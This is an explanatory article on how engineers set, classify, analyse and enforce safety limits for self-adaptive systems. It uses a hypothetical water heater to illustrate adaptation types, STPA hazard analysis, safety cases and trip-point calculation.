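# How people set, enforce and check limits on autonomous systems that adapt while running

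## Systems that adapt while running, and what a limit on them is

A self-adaptive system is a machine or program that changes its own settings, plans or learned models while it operates, in response to changes in its surroundings, its own condition or what people want from it. Each such change is an *adaptation*. According to the research roadmap *Generative AI for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2025), the usual reason for building these systems is that some uncertainties are hard or impossible to deal with before operation begins. In *Verification of Adaptive Systems* (2016), a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues reported that industrial plant control and missile guidance, among other fields, already used them effectively. Civil aviation did not use them at the time.

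A system that adapts while running keeps changing after its builders hand it over, so someone has to decide beforehand what it must never do. A *limit* is a condition that people set and the system must not break, however it changes itself.

### Automation, autonomy and adaptation

Automation is the oldest and simplest of the three. Consider a pump that starts when the water in a tank falls to one mark and stops when the water reaches another. The pump is automatic because it carries out rules that people wrote.

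Autonomy is the degree to which a system acts without human intervention. Diemert and Weber (2022), in *Safety-Critical Adaptation in Self-Adaptive Systems*, use the example of a robot that delivers parcels along city pavements. It has to find the edges of the pavement, work out its own position and reach the address with no driver. The robot is autonomous but not self-adaptive if it has a single fixed configuration, and it is both if it can switch between several profiles for different pavements and weather while on the road. Self-adaptation requires some autonomy, because the system itself determines when to adjust, but the amount can be small, as in an adaptive thermostat.

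European law also distinguishes autonomy from adaptiveness. The European Commission's non-binding *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) say that, of the two, only autonomy is necessary for a system to count as AI. They also offer a rough test for adaptation, which is that the system may afterwards give different results for the same inputs. The test is rough because an ordinary controller with a memory of past readings can do that too. The legal term is narrower than the engineering one. The EU's AI Act ties adaptiveness to self-learning, but a machine that switches among ten stored settings adapts in the engineering sense without learning.

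Machine learning does not by itself make a system adaptive either. The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* separates "learned" AI, which engineers train beforehand and then freeze, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in the operating environment. Like the pump, a neural network with frozen weights does not change once it is in service.

The changes a system makes while running can be small or large. The workshop report *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) lists parameters, components, modes and tasks as things a system can adapt. The drone in *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems* (2026) changes its task when its energy runs low, abandoning the mission and landing.

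### The working part and the adapting part

Recent work mostly uses the computer scientist Danny Weyns's definition, which requires a self-adaptive system to handle change and uncertainty with little or no human help and to have two distinct parts. The *working part* (called the managed system in the literature) does the job. The *adapting part* (the managing system) monitors the working part and its surroundings and changes the working part's configuration. *State of the Art on Self-adaptive Systems* (Mahdavi Hezavehi, 2025) gives the example of a network of battery-powered sensors, in which the working part collects the data and the adapting part minimizes the energy this takes.

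Diemert and Weber point out that this split helps designers look for dangerous states. Only the working part interacts with the world, so harm arises there even when a bad choice by the adapting part caused it. Designers can therefore concentrate on the boundary between the working part and its environment, though they still have to trace the causes back into the adapting part.

Diemert and Weber's main example is a water heater, simple enough to work through with numbers. Water flows in at a varying temperature and rate, a heating element warms it, and an equal amount flows out. An operator chooses the temperature wanted, the *setpoint*. A controller of the very common proportional-integral-derivative (PID) type then sets the heating power $u$ from the error $e$, the gap between setpoint and outflow temperature:

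$$u(t) = K_p\,e(t) + K_i\int_0^t e(s)\,ds + K_d\,\frac{de(t)}{dt}$$

The first term depends on the present gap, the second on the gap accumulated over time, and the third on how fast the gap is closing. The three multipliers, $K_p$, $K_i$ and $K_d$, are the *gains*. Larger gains generally make heating faster but increase the risk of overshooting the setpoint.

One set of gains rarely suits every condition. Each extra kilowatt eventually raises the outflow temperature by about 2.4 °C at a flow of 0.1 litres per second, but only half as much at 0.2 litres per second. Gains that work well at a fast flow can therefore make the temperature overshoot when the flow drops. To handle this, the heater has an adapting part that retunes the gains. Its goal is for the outflow to reach a raised setpoint in less than 60 seconds. A hazard occurs when the outflow exceeds 90 °C for more than 2 seconds.

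The heater is hypothetical, and Diemert and Weber concede that they would probably simply fit a real one with an independent cut-out. They use it to represent machines such as the delivery robot, where such a device may not be feasible or may itself adapt.

### One turn of the loop

Most designs for the part of a system that does the adapting follow a pattern called MAPE-K, named after its four steps (monitor, analyse, plan, execute) and the knowledge they share. It comes from IBM's work on "autonomic computing" in the early 2000s, which was inspired by the way the nervous system regulates the body without conscious effort. *Self-Healing Visual Recovery for Autonomous Ground Vehicles Using Camera-Only Visual Odometry* (2026) calls it the most widely adopted framework for organising adaptation.

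Suppose the heater's operator raises the setpoint from 60 to 80 °C. (The figures in this example are invented.)

- **Monitor.** The adapting part records the inflow temperature, flow rate, heating power and outflow temperature, and updates its model of the heater in the shared knowledge store. The outflow takes 85 seconds to reach 80 °C.
- **Analyse.** It compares 85 seconds with the goal of 60, finds the goal missed and generates candidate sets of gains. Each candidate is an *adaptation option*, one configuration that the adapting part can choose. By its model, option A would reach the setpoint in 50 seconds and peak at 84 °C. Option B would take 35 seconds, peak at 93 °C and stay above 90 °C for 4 seconds.
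- **Plan.** It selects the best option and works out how to get from the present gains to the new ones.
- **Execute.** It writes the new gains into the controller, and the loop starts again.

Both options meet the goal of "less than 60 seconds". A planner that ranks them by speed picks B and creates the hazard, even though every component works as its makers intended. Ruling out B requires a limit, which is a separate condition that the planner cannot violate to gain speed.

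Switching to a new setting needs as much scrutiny as the setting itself. Diemert and Weber call an adaptation safe only if each option is safe once in place and the steps of switching to it are also safe. Suppose the heater's controller has accumulated an error of 100 degree-seconds and $K_i$ is 0.1, so the integral term contributes 10 kW to the commanded power. Doubling $K_i$ at that instant raises the contribution to 20 kW, although the water is no colder. Switching between two safe sets of gains can therefore be unsafe unless the designer also adjusts the accumulated error.

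### Why approving a fixed design is not enough

Certification of safety-related equipment ordinarily deals with a finished design. The applicant states what the equipment should do, tests it against those requirements and submits the evidence. The equipment that goes into service must then match what the authority approved. Wilkinson and colleagues point out that this process assumes people can specify, predict and verify correct behaviour before operation. Aviation's test methods build in the same assumption. *Regulatory Considerations for Adaptive Systems* traces the difficulty of certifying adaptive systems to DO-178B and DO-178C, the standards for airborne software, whose requirements-based testing assumes that the software does not adapt.

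In the heater example, an engineer tests one set of gains under every inflow condition and finds no hazard. On the heater's second day in service, the adapting part replaces those gains with another set. The test record is still accurate for the original gains, but the heater no longer uses them.

The engineer could not test every case on the rig in advance. If each of the three gains can take 100 values, there are a million sets of gains. Testing each set at every combination of ten inflow temperatures and ten flow rates, at one minute per trial, would take about 190 years. Simulation is much faster, and mathematical analysis can sometimes show at once that a whole range of gains is safe. But both depend on a model of the heater, and neither helps much when nobody can list the options beforehand, as when the adapting part rewrites a neural network.

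Aviation's history suggests that this was the real obstacle. In *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software*, Jacklin (2008) observed that aircraft already used gain scheduling, in which a controller moves between gains that engineers worked out in advance for different flight conditions. But control systems that learned in flight had not reached commercial use after five decades of research, and Jacklin blamed the certification process. The FAA still treats learning systems as a research topic in its roadmap. It says that assurance has to address the learning itself, because nobody can qualify each version of such a system.

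Part of the problem also affects learned systems that do not adapt. In a 2024 concept paper, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) found existing development methods unsuited to machine learning, and the FAA makes a similar point about frozen networks, whose thousands of weights no designer can trace back to a requirement. A learned system that also adapts has this problem in addition to those caused by adaptation. European guidance is moving toward covering such systems. A draft that EASA (2026) put out for comment until August extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error, and to "advanced automation" with no user present.

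In *A Safety-Case Approach for Certifying Adaptive Systems*, Rushby (2009) argued that standards work by accumulating experience, so they suit conservative fields but fail where new designs arrive faster than experience does. This diagnosis has held up well. Rushby proposed that the applicant instead argue explicitly that the particular system is safe.

### Hazard, operating domain and safety case

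An *accident* is an unplanned event that causes a loss, such as injury, damage or pollution. A *hazard* is a state of the system that leads to an accident if the surroundings are bad enough. For example, water running from a tap at 93 °C is a hazard, and it leads to an accident if someone's hand is under the tap. The designer cannot control whether a hand is there, and so works to prevent the hazard.

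The *operating domain* is the stated conditions under which people allow the system to run. For the heater, these would be ranges of inflow temperature and flow rate; for the delivery robot, perhaps fair weather and certain downtown streets. A narrow domain makes safety easier to show but the machine less useful. The domain can also change without notice. Diemert and Weber imagine a city that paints some pavement edges bright red to mark no-stopping zones, after which the robot may no longer detect where the pavement ends.

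Within that domain, the heater's first limit is that the outflow must not stay above 90 °C for more than 2 seconds, whatever gains are in force. This limit follows from the heater's hazard. Limits can also apply to the adaptations, such as a ceiling on each gain or a ban on retuning while the water is heating.

A *safety case* is a written argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Tim Kelly gave it its modern form in the late 1990s, and the car industry's functional safety standard, ISO 26262, requires one. In some other industries, engineers produce test and inspection reports but never write down why these show that the system is safe. People may get by with an unwritten argument for a fixed machine, but each change to an adaptive one may make a premise of the argument false, and people need a written list of the premises to check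 which ones still hold.

### Who sets the limits, and in what order

Four parties usually help set the limits. A regulator sets limits that apply to every installation, such as a maximum temperature at public taps. The designer, who knows how the controller behaves, decides which gains the adapting part may change and by how much. The owner adds limits to suit the site, since a care home may need a lower maximum than a laundry. The shift operator chooses the setpoint and, if the owner permits it, can turn adaptation off. A workable rule is that each party may tighten the limits set by those above it but not loosen them.

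The adapting part does not belong on the list. If it can overwrite the 90 °C figure in its own knowledge store, that figure is just another setting, not a limit. The FAA is also firm that when automation takes over something people used to do, responsibility shifts from the human operator to the system designer, not to the software. The designer must also specify which duties stay with people.

The work itself falls into six tasks:

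1. **Decide what may change.** For the heater, the three gains within stated ranges, and neither the setpoint nor the calibration of the thermometer.
2. **Write the limits**, starting from the hazards, in terms that an instrument can measure.
3. **Assign human roles.** A person may approve each retuning or merely watch and intervene. Pfister (2025), in *Human-Machine Collaboration and Ethical Considerations in Adaptive Cyber-Physical Systems*, points out that people are hard to fit into these loops because they and machines work at different paces.
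4. **Enforce the limits while the system runs**, by means that do not depend on the adapting part being right. One robot that Farrell and colleagues describe, for inspecting nuclear facilities, is to have a safety system physically separate from its controls.
5. **Verify**, before the system enters service, that the limits hold for every change it can make and that the enforcement works.
6. **Maintain** the limits and the evidence for them. Scale builds up on the heating element, the thermometer drifts, and a new supply main may bring in colder water than anyone tested.

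In practice, engineers sometimes have to return to an earlier task. For example, an engineer who cannot show in the fifth task that a range of gains is safe has to go back to the first and allow the system to change less.

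## Deciding how much the system may change about itself

The more a system may change about itself, the less its designers can prove before it enters service. Diemert and Weber framed this trade-off as a choice among four types of adaptation, numbered 0 to III. The types differ in whether a change can affect a safety-critical function (one whose misbehaviour could contribute to a hazard), whether the designer knows the possible adaptations beforehand, and whether the safety case has to change while the system runs.

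The designer has to assign a type to each adaptation rather than to the whole machine. A delivery robot, for example, might adapt its speech recognition to a local accent and its steering to wet pavement, and these need separate classifications. The designer therefore starts by listing everything the adapting part can alter, including settings that nobody expects it to change. For each adaptation, the list gives the parameters, their permitted values and any rule that links them, such as allowing a high $K_i$ only when $K_p$ is also high.

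### Type 0: changes that cannot touch a safety function

A Type 0 adaptation has no effect on any safety-critical function. The safety case must include an argument for this before the system enters service, and it does not change afterwards.

An independent cut-out makes the heater Type 0. A separate device measures the outflow temperature and, if it passes 90 °C, closes a valve and disconnects the heating power within 2 seconds. The safety case must show that the cut-out is reliable and that retuning cannot impair it. It doesn't have to cover the gains, so the adapting part can use methods that nobody knows how to verify. The robot's speech recognition could also be Type 0 without such a device if it ran on its own computer and network, with no connection to the motion controls.

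A cut-out gives the system more freedom to change itself, with less argument needed to show it is safe, than any other type of limit. But it works only where some simple action makes the system safe, as stopping does for a heater but not for an aircraft in flight. The building also loses hot water each time the cut-out trips, so a badly tuned heater may be safe but useless.

### Type I: a menu of options, each safe everywhere

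Type I adaptations affect safety, but the designer defines all the options in advance. The safety case has to show that the adapting part can apply only those options, that each one is safe throughout the operating domain, and that switching between them is safe. The safety case does not change while the system is in service.

In the heater's Type I version, the adapting part chooses among ten preset gain settings. Analysis and simulation have shown that none of them can cause the hazard. Diemert and Weber allow even an infinite set of settings, such as a continuous range of gains, provided that the proof covers all of them. Testing only the extremes of the range would not be enough, because a combination of gains in the middle may behave worse.

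A poor choice from this menu can waste energy or time, but it cannot create the hazard. Diemert and Weber therefore treat the use of machine learning as a separate question from the type, and the adaptation remains Type I even if a learning algorithm makes the choice. *Generative AI for Self-Adaptive Systems* reports that researchers have begun using language models to generate adaptation plans, and the same reasoning applies to them. A model that writes a new plan produces an option that nobody has examined. If the software accepts only a number from 1 to 10 from the model, the model cannot add options to the menu.

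Allowing only settings that are safe in all water conditions reduces performance. A setting that works very well in cold, fast water but overheats slow, warm water has to be excluded, even for a building where the water is always cold.

### Type II: options that are safe only under stated conditions

Type II allows such settings again, each under a stated condition. The heater again has ten settings. It starts on option 1, which is conservative and safe for a wide range of inflows. Option 9 has large gains and is safe only when the inflow is fast and colder than 2 °C, as it might be in a northern town. Before choosing option 9, the adapting part records the inflow for an extended period and checks statistically that the condition holds. It then changes the gains and adds the new condition and the evidence for it to the safety case, part of which is now stored in the heater's own knowledge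 store. Diemert and Weber want an operator to be able to look up which conditions currently apply.

The safety case needs two arguments that a Type I safety case does not. The first is that the conditions hold whenever the system applies an option. The second is either that the system responds safely if the conditions stop holding, or that they stop holding rarely enough to be acceptable.

The second argument is usually harder to make. Suppose the heater is using about 65 kW to warm 0.2 litres of water per second from 2 to 80 °C, and someone half-closes a valve upstream, cutting the flow to 0.1 litres per second. The same power would eventually boil the water, so the controller has to reduce it in time, and nobody has shown that it will do so with option 9 at that flow. An hourly average of the flow is good evidence for adopting option 9, but a minute after the valve moves, the average is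 still 0.198 litres per second. The heater therefore needs a slow test for entering option 9 and a much faster one for leaving it.

Some conditions are also hard to measure. A thermometer can show whether water is below 2 °C, but *CUBICS* (2026), a paper on estimating the performance of safety-relevant machine learning, notes that a system may not be able to tell for certain whether it is in a context such as rain or night.

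Diemert and Weber's first version of Type II required each adaptation to tighten the conditions further, so a heater that adopted option 9 in January could never have gone back to option 1 in spring. They dropped this rule in *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023), and a system may now return to an earlier configuration whenever that configuration's conditions hold.

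### Type III: options judged at run time

In Type III, the designer cannot list the options, or there are too many to check, so the system must judge each one itself. Diemert and Weber's example replaces the heater's PID controller with a neural network, whose weights and layers the adapting part can change. Each candidate network must pass a set of simulated scenarios before it takes over, which is a simple form of change gate. The heater then adds the results to its safety case. It also tracks the total time the outflow spends within 5 per cent of the 90 °C limit, and resets the controller if this exceeds, say, 60 seconds in an hour.

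Before service, the safety case must argue that:

- the adaptation is reasonably safe on the evidence available so far, such as extensive simulation;
- the procedure for judging candidates is suitable, even if it has limitations;
- the system will not apply a candidate that it has judged unsafe;
- switching is safe;
- the system detects and responds to warning signs in its safety performance indicators (quantities such as the time spent near 90 °C).

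During service, the system adds live measurements and the evidence for each new option. Diemert and Weber borrow the underlying idea from Koopman and Wagner's work on self-driving cars. Koopman and Wagner accept that some uncertainty will remain after rigorous design and rely on close monitoring from then on.

Safety then depends on how good the run-time test is. Suppose one candidate network in 20 has a flaw that would overheat the water in 1 per cent of heating cycles, and the test consists of 100 scenarios typical of real use. A flawed candidate passes with probability $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$. If the heater tests one candidate a day, it will test about 18 flawed ones a year and accept six or seven. A thousand scenarios would catch nearly all of them. But if the simulator leaves out the scale on the heating element, every scenario contains the same error, and adding more scenarios does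 not help.

A long series of acceptable changes can also add up to an unacceptable one. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) describes "practical drift", in which small, initially harmless trade-offs between safety and performance gradually reduce the safety margins. The system still appears safe while running at a higher risk than anyone approved. A heater that keeps replacing its network with a slightly faster one could drift this way, with each version peaking a little nearer to 90 °C.

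### Freezing the model before release

The alternative to all four types is to let the system change nothing about itself in service. The FAA would call any trained model in such a system "learned" rather than "learning" AI. Engineers may collect data from service and train a better version, but each new version has to go through safety assurance before release, which limits how often they can update.

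A learning AI system starts using each new version of itself as soon as it makes it. If 1,000 water heaters each updated their networks after every heating cycle, 50 times a day, they would produce 50,000 versions a day. Each version depends on the water that one heater received, so engineers cannot examine it beforehand, and approving one heater's network gives little assurance about another's. The FAA concludes that designers must build assurance into the learning process or into the operating environment. It also warns that a system may learn something that is anomalous or does not generalise. For example, a heater might adapt to a week of unusually warm inflow and then behave badly when the cold water returns.

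The Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), a British professional body, reached a similar conclusion about industrial equipment in *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024). It calls online learning that can affect safety inconsistent with conventional standards, because these require an impact assessment and renewed verification and validation after any change and before the system returns to operation. For lower-risk uses, it suggests that the learning take place in a separate system that cannot influence the operation, and that engineers re-validate each change before introducing it. For example, a heater could learn on a copy of its controller, with an engineer releasing new gains every few months.

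The FAA's distinction does not match the four types. A heater that learns which of ten proven settings to use is learning AI, yet its adaptation is Type I. Its versions still cannot be approved one by one, but this matters much less because every version can use only those ten settings.

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC are stricter than Diemert and Weber here. Their technical report, which the Bureau of Indian Standards republished as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), gives an example classification that permits learning in operation only where the AI is outside the safety function and segregation prevents it from affecting that function. Guidance is still developing, and the comment period for a draft set of application examples, Part 3 of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, closed in April 2026.

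Freezing a model stops it from changing, but its surroundings can still change. ISO and IEC give the example of a model that estimates how close an operator may safely stand to a machine. If someone later speeds up the machine, the model's answers become wrong although neither the model nor its inputs have changed. A frozen system therefore still needs monitoring and a way to release corrections. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, describes a setup in which monitoring during operation triggers a new safety evaluation when conditions change.

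### Choosing a type

The designer has to weigh what each extra freedom adds against what it takes to assure. Suppose simulations of the heater in cold, fast water give these (invented) times to reach a raised setpoint:

| Design | Time to setpoint | What the safety case relies on in service |
|---|---|---|
| One frozen setting | 90 s | Inflow staying within the operating domain |
| Type I menu | 70 s | The same, plus a menu that stays closed |
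| Type II menu | 45 s | Also inflow readings, and leaving a setting in time |
| Type III network | 40 s | The simulator and the monitoring |

Type II is enough to meet a goal of 60 seconds. Type III would save another 5 seconds, which the goal doesn't require, and would make the safety case depend on a simulator. If the owner would accept 75 seconds, Type I would be enough and safety would no longer depend on the flow meter, so it is worth asking the owner before designing anything more elaborate. With an independent cut-out in place, the heater could use the 40-second network as a Type 0 adaptation.

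One workable procedure is to go through the following steps for each adaptation and stop at the first that meets the goals:

1. **Try freezing.** Check whether a fixed design, with occasional re-releases, is good enough.
2. **Look for independent protection.** If a separate device can make the system safe whatever the adapting part does, and the adaptation cannot impair it, use Type 0.
3. **Write the menu.** Define the options and try to show that each is safe throughout the domain. Strike out those that fail. If the rest are good enough, use Type I.
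4. **Add conditions.** Restore a struck-out option only if the system can measure its conditions, notice in time when they stop holding, and fall back to an option that is safe everywhere. This gives Type II.
5. **Ask for less.** Narrow the operating domain or relax the goal, then go through the earlier steps again.
6. **Consider Type III** only if the harm from a bad option would be small enough to tolerate the remaining doubt.

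The last step requires judging how bad an accident would be, because the types rank only how uncertain people are about safety. Diemert and Weber suggest that regulators use the types alongside existing risk levels, such as the A to D scale for cars in ISO 26262.

For AI in general, the IET recommends a different order: applying existing safety standards where possible, otherwise justifying equivalent principles, and separating the AI from safety functions only if both fail. A good reason to try separation earlier for a system that keeps changing is that engineers can argue for it once, whereas arguments for the other two options have to cover every change the system might make.

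### Common misclassifications

The worst mistake is to call an adaptation Type 0 when it shares something with the protection. Suppose the cut-out and the controller use the same thermometer, and the adapting part may recalibrate it. If it wrongly subtracts 5 °C to correct for drift, water at 93 °C reads as 88 °C and the cut-out does nothing. Standards for some equipment prohibit this. The Czech product-standards database Informační systém Uvádění výrobků na trh includes a text on protective systems for industrial furnaces, which requires the protective systems' sensors to be independent of the process control system. The two systems may exchange information only if this cannot compromise the protection.

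Interference through a shared processor is easier to miss. In an example from Diemert and Weber, a probe, which collects measurements for the adapting part, makes so many network requests that critical tasks in the controller run short of processor time. Because the probe only reads data, people are unlikely to list it among the things that change the system.

An adaptation can also leave the protection intact but make it act more often. Suppose the cut-out fails once in every 100 times it has to act. If the heater overheats once in ten years, the cut-out misses an overheating about once in 1,000 years. If more aggressive gains make the heater overheat once a year, the cut-out misses one about once in 100 years, although it is as reliable as before. Under the ISO and IEC scheme, AI that changes how often a safety system has to act has an indirect impact on safety, and AI in that class may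 learn only during development. Diemert and Weber's heater with a cut-out could therefore qualify as Type 0 without meeting the ISO and IEC requirements.

A menu can also fail if the stored list is corrupted, or if a programmer adds code that blends settings 3 and 4 into one that nobody has checked. The evidence may also cover less than the claim. If engineers simulated inflows from 5 to 20 °C but the operating domain starts at 1 °C, the supposed Type I menu is Type II, with a condition that nobody wrote down.

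Teams can also make the opposite mistake of assuming that anything involving machine learning must be Type III. They may then abandon a good design, or spend months building run-time tests for ten settings that they could have proved safe beforehand.

### How far to rely on the taxonomy

Diemert and Weber's concept paper illustrates the four types with only one example, the heater, which they called clearly insufficient to show that the types apply widely. They acknowledged that other types may exist, that the criteria may be too precise or too abstract to use in practice, and that the obligations may be too weak to convince anyone or too demanding to meet.

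Diemert and Weber partly tested the types in their 2023 paper by classifying three systems: the heater (Type II), a wireless sensor network that alerts security staff (Type III) and an unmanned underwater vehicle (Type III). They could apply the types to all three, but they had invented the types themselves and did not test whether other analysts would reach the same results.

The sensor network also exposed a gap in the original definition of a safe adaptation, which covers only changes that the system makes. In one scenario, interference degrades the network while the system's goals conflict, so the planner finds no acceptable configuration and changes nothing. An incident then occurs, and the guards never hear of it. A designer therefore has to check separately for dangers that come from failing to adapt.

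Types II and III also depend on a safety case that can keep up with the system. Software can easily add a new test result to an existing argument, but a change that undermines the argument itself requires new reasoning. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) found that earlier methods for run-time safety cases did not directly address how to regenerate the argument automatically. According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), researchers still have to develop principled rules for how the evidence should evolve.

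Even an up-to-date safety case does not settle how confident engineers should be in it. *CUBICS* notes that run-time monitors typically report only whether the system has violated a constraint, not how likely a failure is. *Confidence in dynamic assurance cases* (Diemert, 2026) found that existing quantitative methods could not account for evidence that changes during operation. Diemert's alternative, Certus, lets engineers express their belief in each claim in words such as "very high" and make that belief depend on the current value of a performance indicator. It then combines these beliefs into an assessment of the whole case. With Certus, confidence in the Type III heater's current network could fall as the outflow spent more time near 90 °C, but engineers would still have to decide by how much.

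## Turning hazards into written limits

A limit is testable if two people looking at the same readings would agree on whether the system had broken it. For example, "the outflow must not stay above 90 °C for more than 2 seconds" is testable, but "the water must not get dangerously hot" is not. Engineers usually arrive at the precise version by working backwards from an accident. In an example from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a reactor's safety analysis assumes a maximum coolant pressure of 1,325 pounds per square inch (about 91 bar), so that figure becomes a limit on how the plant may run. In an adaptive system, the analysis also has to cover the part that makes the changes.

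### From an accident to a constraint

The safety engineer Nancy Leveson developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method for turning hazards into written limits. It treats accidents as failures of control, not only of components. That suits adaptive systems, which can cause harm while every component works as intended. The *STPA Handbook* divides the method into four steps.

The analyst begins by listing the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. For the heater, the loss is a scald and the hazard is overheated water. Thomas recommends describing a hazard as a state of the whole system, without mentioning causes such as a failed thermometer, because naming one cause makes it easy to overlook others. The description should also avoid the word "unsafe", because it doesn't specify the dangerous condition.

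Inverting the hazard gives a constraint, here the heater's 90 °C limit. Another constraint can cover what must happen if the first is violated, such as "if the outflow does exceed 90 °C for more than 2 seconds, the heater must shut off the flow and alert the operator".

Next, the analyst draws the control structure, a diagram of which component commands which and what information comes back. In the heater, the operator gives the controller a setpoint, the adapting part sets the controller's gains, and the controller sets the heating power. Measurements travel the other way. The diagram alone can reveal a flaw, such as a component that lacks the readings it needs to choose safe commands.

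Each controller also relies on a model of what it controls. Thomas notes that the gains of a PID controller represent assumptions about how the process responds, so retuning the heater replaces one set of assumptions about the water with another. Diemert and Weber therefore draw the adapting part's four functions (monitor, analyse, plan and execute) as separate controllers and examine each. They found that most earlier hazard analysis methods for adaptive systems relied on the assumption that the adapting part made its changes correctly.

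### Unsafe actions by the working part and the adapting part

The third step is to look for unsafe control actions, which are commands (or missing commands) that lead to a hazard in a particular context. The table below gives illustrative entries for the four ways a command can go wrong, one per row. Option 9 is the heater's Type II setting for fast, very cold inflow.

| How the command goes wrong | Working part: setting the heating power | Adapting part: writing new gains |
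|---|---|---|
| Missing | Does not reduce power when the flow halves | Does not replace option 9 when the inflow warms to 10 °C |
| Given in the wrong context | Raises power when the outflow is at 89 °C and rising | Writes option 9 when the flow is 0.1 litres per second |
| Too early, too late or out of order | Reduces power 10 seconds after the flow halves | Doubles $K_i$ before adjusting the accumulated error |
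| Stopped too soon or applied too long | Holds full power after the outflow reaches the setpoint | Stops after writing one of the three gains |

Each entry describes the real condition of the water, not the controller's record of it. Thomas asks for this because a wrong record is a cause of the unsafe action, and the analyst deals with causes later. Inverting an entry gives a limit on one component. The bottom right entry, for example, becomes "the controller must adopt all three new gains together or keep all three old ones", a rule few people would think of from the 90 °C figure.

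In the last step, the analyst works out why each unsafe action might happen. Suppose the adapting part writes option 9 when the flow is only 0.1 litres per second. The flow meter's messages may have stopped arriving while the software kept using the last value. Scale may be making the meter read high. Or someone may have half-closed a valve after the adapting part finished averaging the flow. These causes need different remedies, such as rejecting readings more than a second old, checking the meter each year against a measured volume, and checking the current flow just before writing the gains.

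An analyst should record an unsafe action even if a safeguard such as the heater's cut-out would catch it. Thomas argues that the safeguard may fail, and that nobody would deliberately design a controller to depend on it.

Diemert and Weber found eight unsafe control actions for the heater, wrote 12 scenarios that could lead to harm and derived 15 mitigations. In one of the eight, the monitor updates the flow late, so the adapting part chooses gains for conditions that have passed. The work grows quickly with the size of the system. Their underwater vehicle had 45 unsafe control actions.

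It is harder to say how much such an analysis misses. Thomas calls the list of four ways an action can go wrong provably complete, but an analyst can still fail to think of a context. Diemert and Weber wrote only one or two scenarios for each action because there are so many possible combinations. They also did not test whether their version finds more than ordinary STPA.

### Five things a limit can bind

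The constraints that come out of this analysis bind different things. It helps to sort them, because a list that covers only one kind probably has gaps. For the heater, with invented figures:

| What the limit binds | Example |
|---|---|
| Physical state | Outflow above 90 °C for at most 2 seconds |
| Size or rate of an action | Heating power at most 70 kW, rising by at most 10 kW per second |
| Adjustable parameters | $K_i$ at most 0.2 |
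| Operating domain | Inflow between 1 and 20 °C |
| Authority | No restart after a trip until a person resets the heater |

**Physical state.** Power grids have some of the most developed limits of this kind. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the grid's reliability standards, and its *SOL White Paper* proposed defining "system operating limit" to cover equipment ratings, voltage limits and stability limits. Operators apply these limits to the grid as it is and as it would be after a contingency, such as the loss of a line. The grid can therefore be in breach even when every reading is normal, because one more failure would overload equipment. *FAC-011-4*, NERC's standard for setting the limits, requires a voltage limit for each station unless the documented method exempts it.

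Some grid limits also include a deadline for correcting a violation. Operators have at most 30 minutes if the violation could endanger the wider network. *Order Granting Clarification* (2008), from the US energy regulator FERC, adds that exceeding such a limit is acceptable only after a contingency, while operators are acting to end the violation. The heater's limit has the same form, but allows 2 seconds instead of 30 minutes.

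A limit on the physical state can also cap how bad an accident could be. Part 53 of the US federal reactor rules requires limits on the inventory of radioactive material that an accident could release.

A limit on the size or rate of an action can be a minimum as well as a maximum. In Thomas's aircraft example, the automatic brakes must apply at least a stated level of braking after landing. They also must not brake unevenly, because that could turn the aircraft off the runway.

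**Adjustable parameters.** US reactor licences limit the settings of automatic protective devices. *Technical specifications*, a rule in the eCFR, requires the plant to choose each setting so that the device corrects an abnormal situation before the reactor exceeds a safety limit. The trip-point calculation below gives such a setting for the heater.

Engineers call a road vehicle's **operating domain** its operational design domain. The first version of UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, confined the system to speeds of up to 60 km/h on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists, with a physical separation between opposing traffic. Those conditions are fairly easy to check. Burton and McDermid (2023), in *Closing the gaps*, point out that developers may not be able to model a more open domain completely, and then they cannot tell whether their test data cover it.

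A geofence is a domain limit drawn on a map. Javed, Ul Muram and Punnekkat, in *Controlling interactions with other systems*, derived geofences from a hazard analysis of a quarry with driverless haulers and tested them in simulation. Some were fixed, such as one around the loading point, where only one hauler was allowed at a time and a second had to wait at the entrance until the central server let it in. Others applied only at certain times, such as during site visits, or under certain conditions, and others moved with the vehicles. When a simulated hauler's brakes failed, the system closed the area around it and ordered other haulers to drive away. The fixed geofences still restricted a hauler if the server sent it a wrong route, so they are useful against planning errors.

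**Authority limits** cover what the system may do on its own. The eCFR rule requires the operating company to shut down a reactor that exceeds a safety limit and not restart it until the Commission gives permission. The designer of an adaptive system should write such limits for adaptations as well as for physical actions. The heater might be allowed to return to its most conservative gains at any time but need an engineer's permission to use option 9.

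### Working out a trip point

Protection that waits until the water reaches 90 °C acts too late to keep it below 90 °C. The *trip point* is the measured value at which protection acts, and it has to be low enough to allow for delay and measurement error:

$$T_{\text{trip}} = T_{\text{limit}} - r_{\max}\,t_{\text{delay}} - \varepsilon$$

Here $r_{\max}$ is the fastest rate at which the temperature can rise, $t_{\text{delay}}$ is the total delay and $\varepsilon$ is the largest error of the thermometer. With illustrative values of 2 °C per second, 1.5 seconds and 1 °C, the trip point is

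$$90 - 2 \times 1.5 - 1 = 86\ \text{°C}.$$

In the worst case, the thermometer shows 86 °C when the water is at 87 °C. The water then warms by another 3 °C before the protection takes effect, and peaks at 90 °C.

The total delay runs from the moment the water reaches the trip point to the moment it stops getting hotter. It includes the thermometer's lag, the time between readings, the time the valve or switch takes to move, and any time the hot element keeps warming the water after shutoff. Engineers who count only the software's response time will set the trip point too high.

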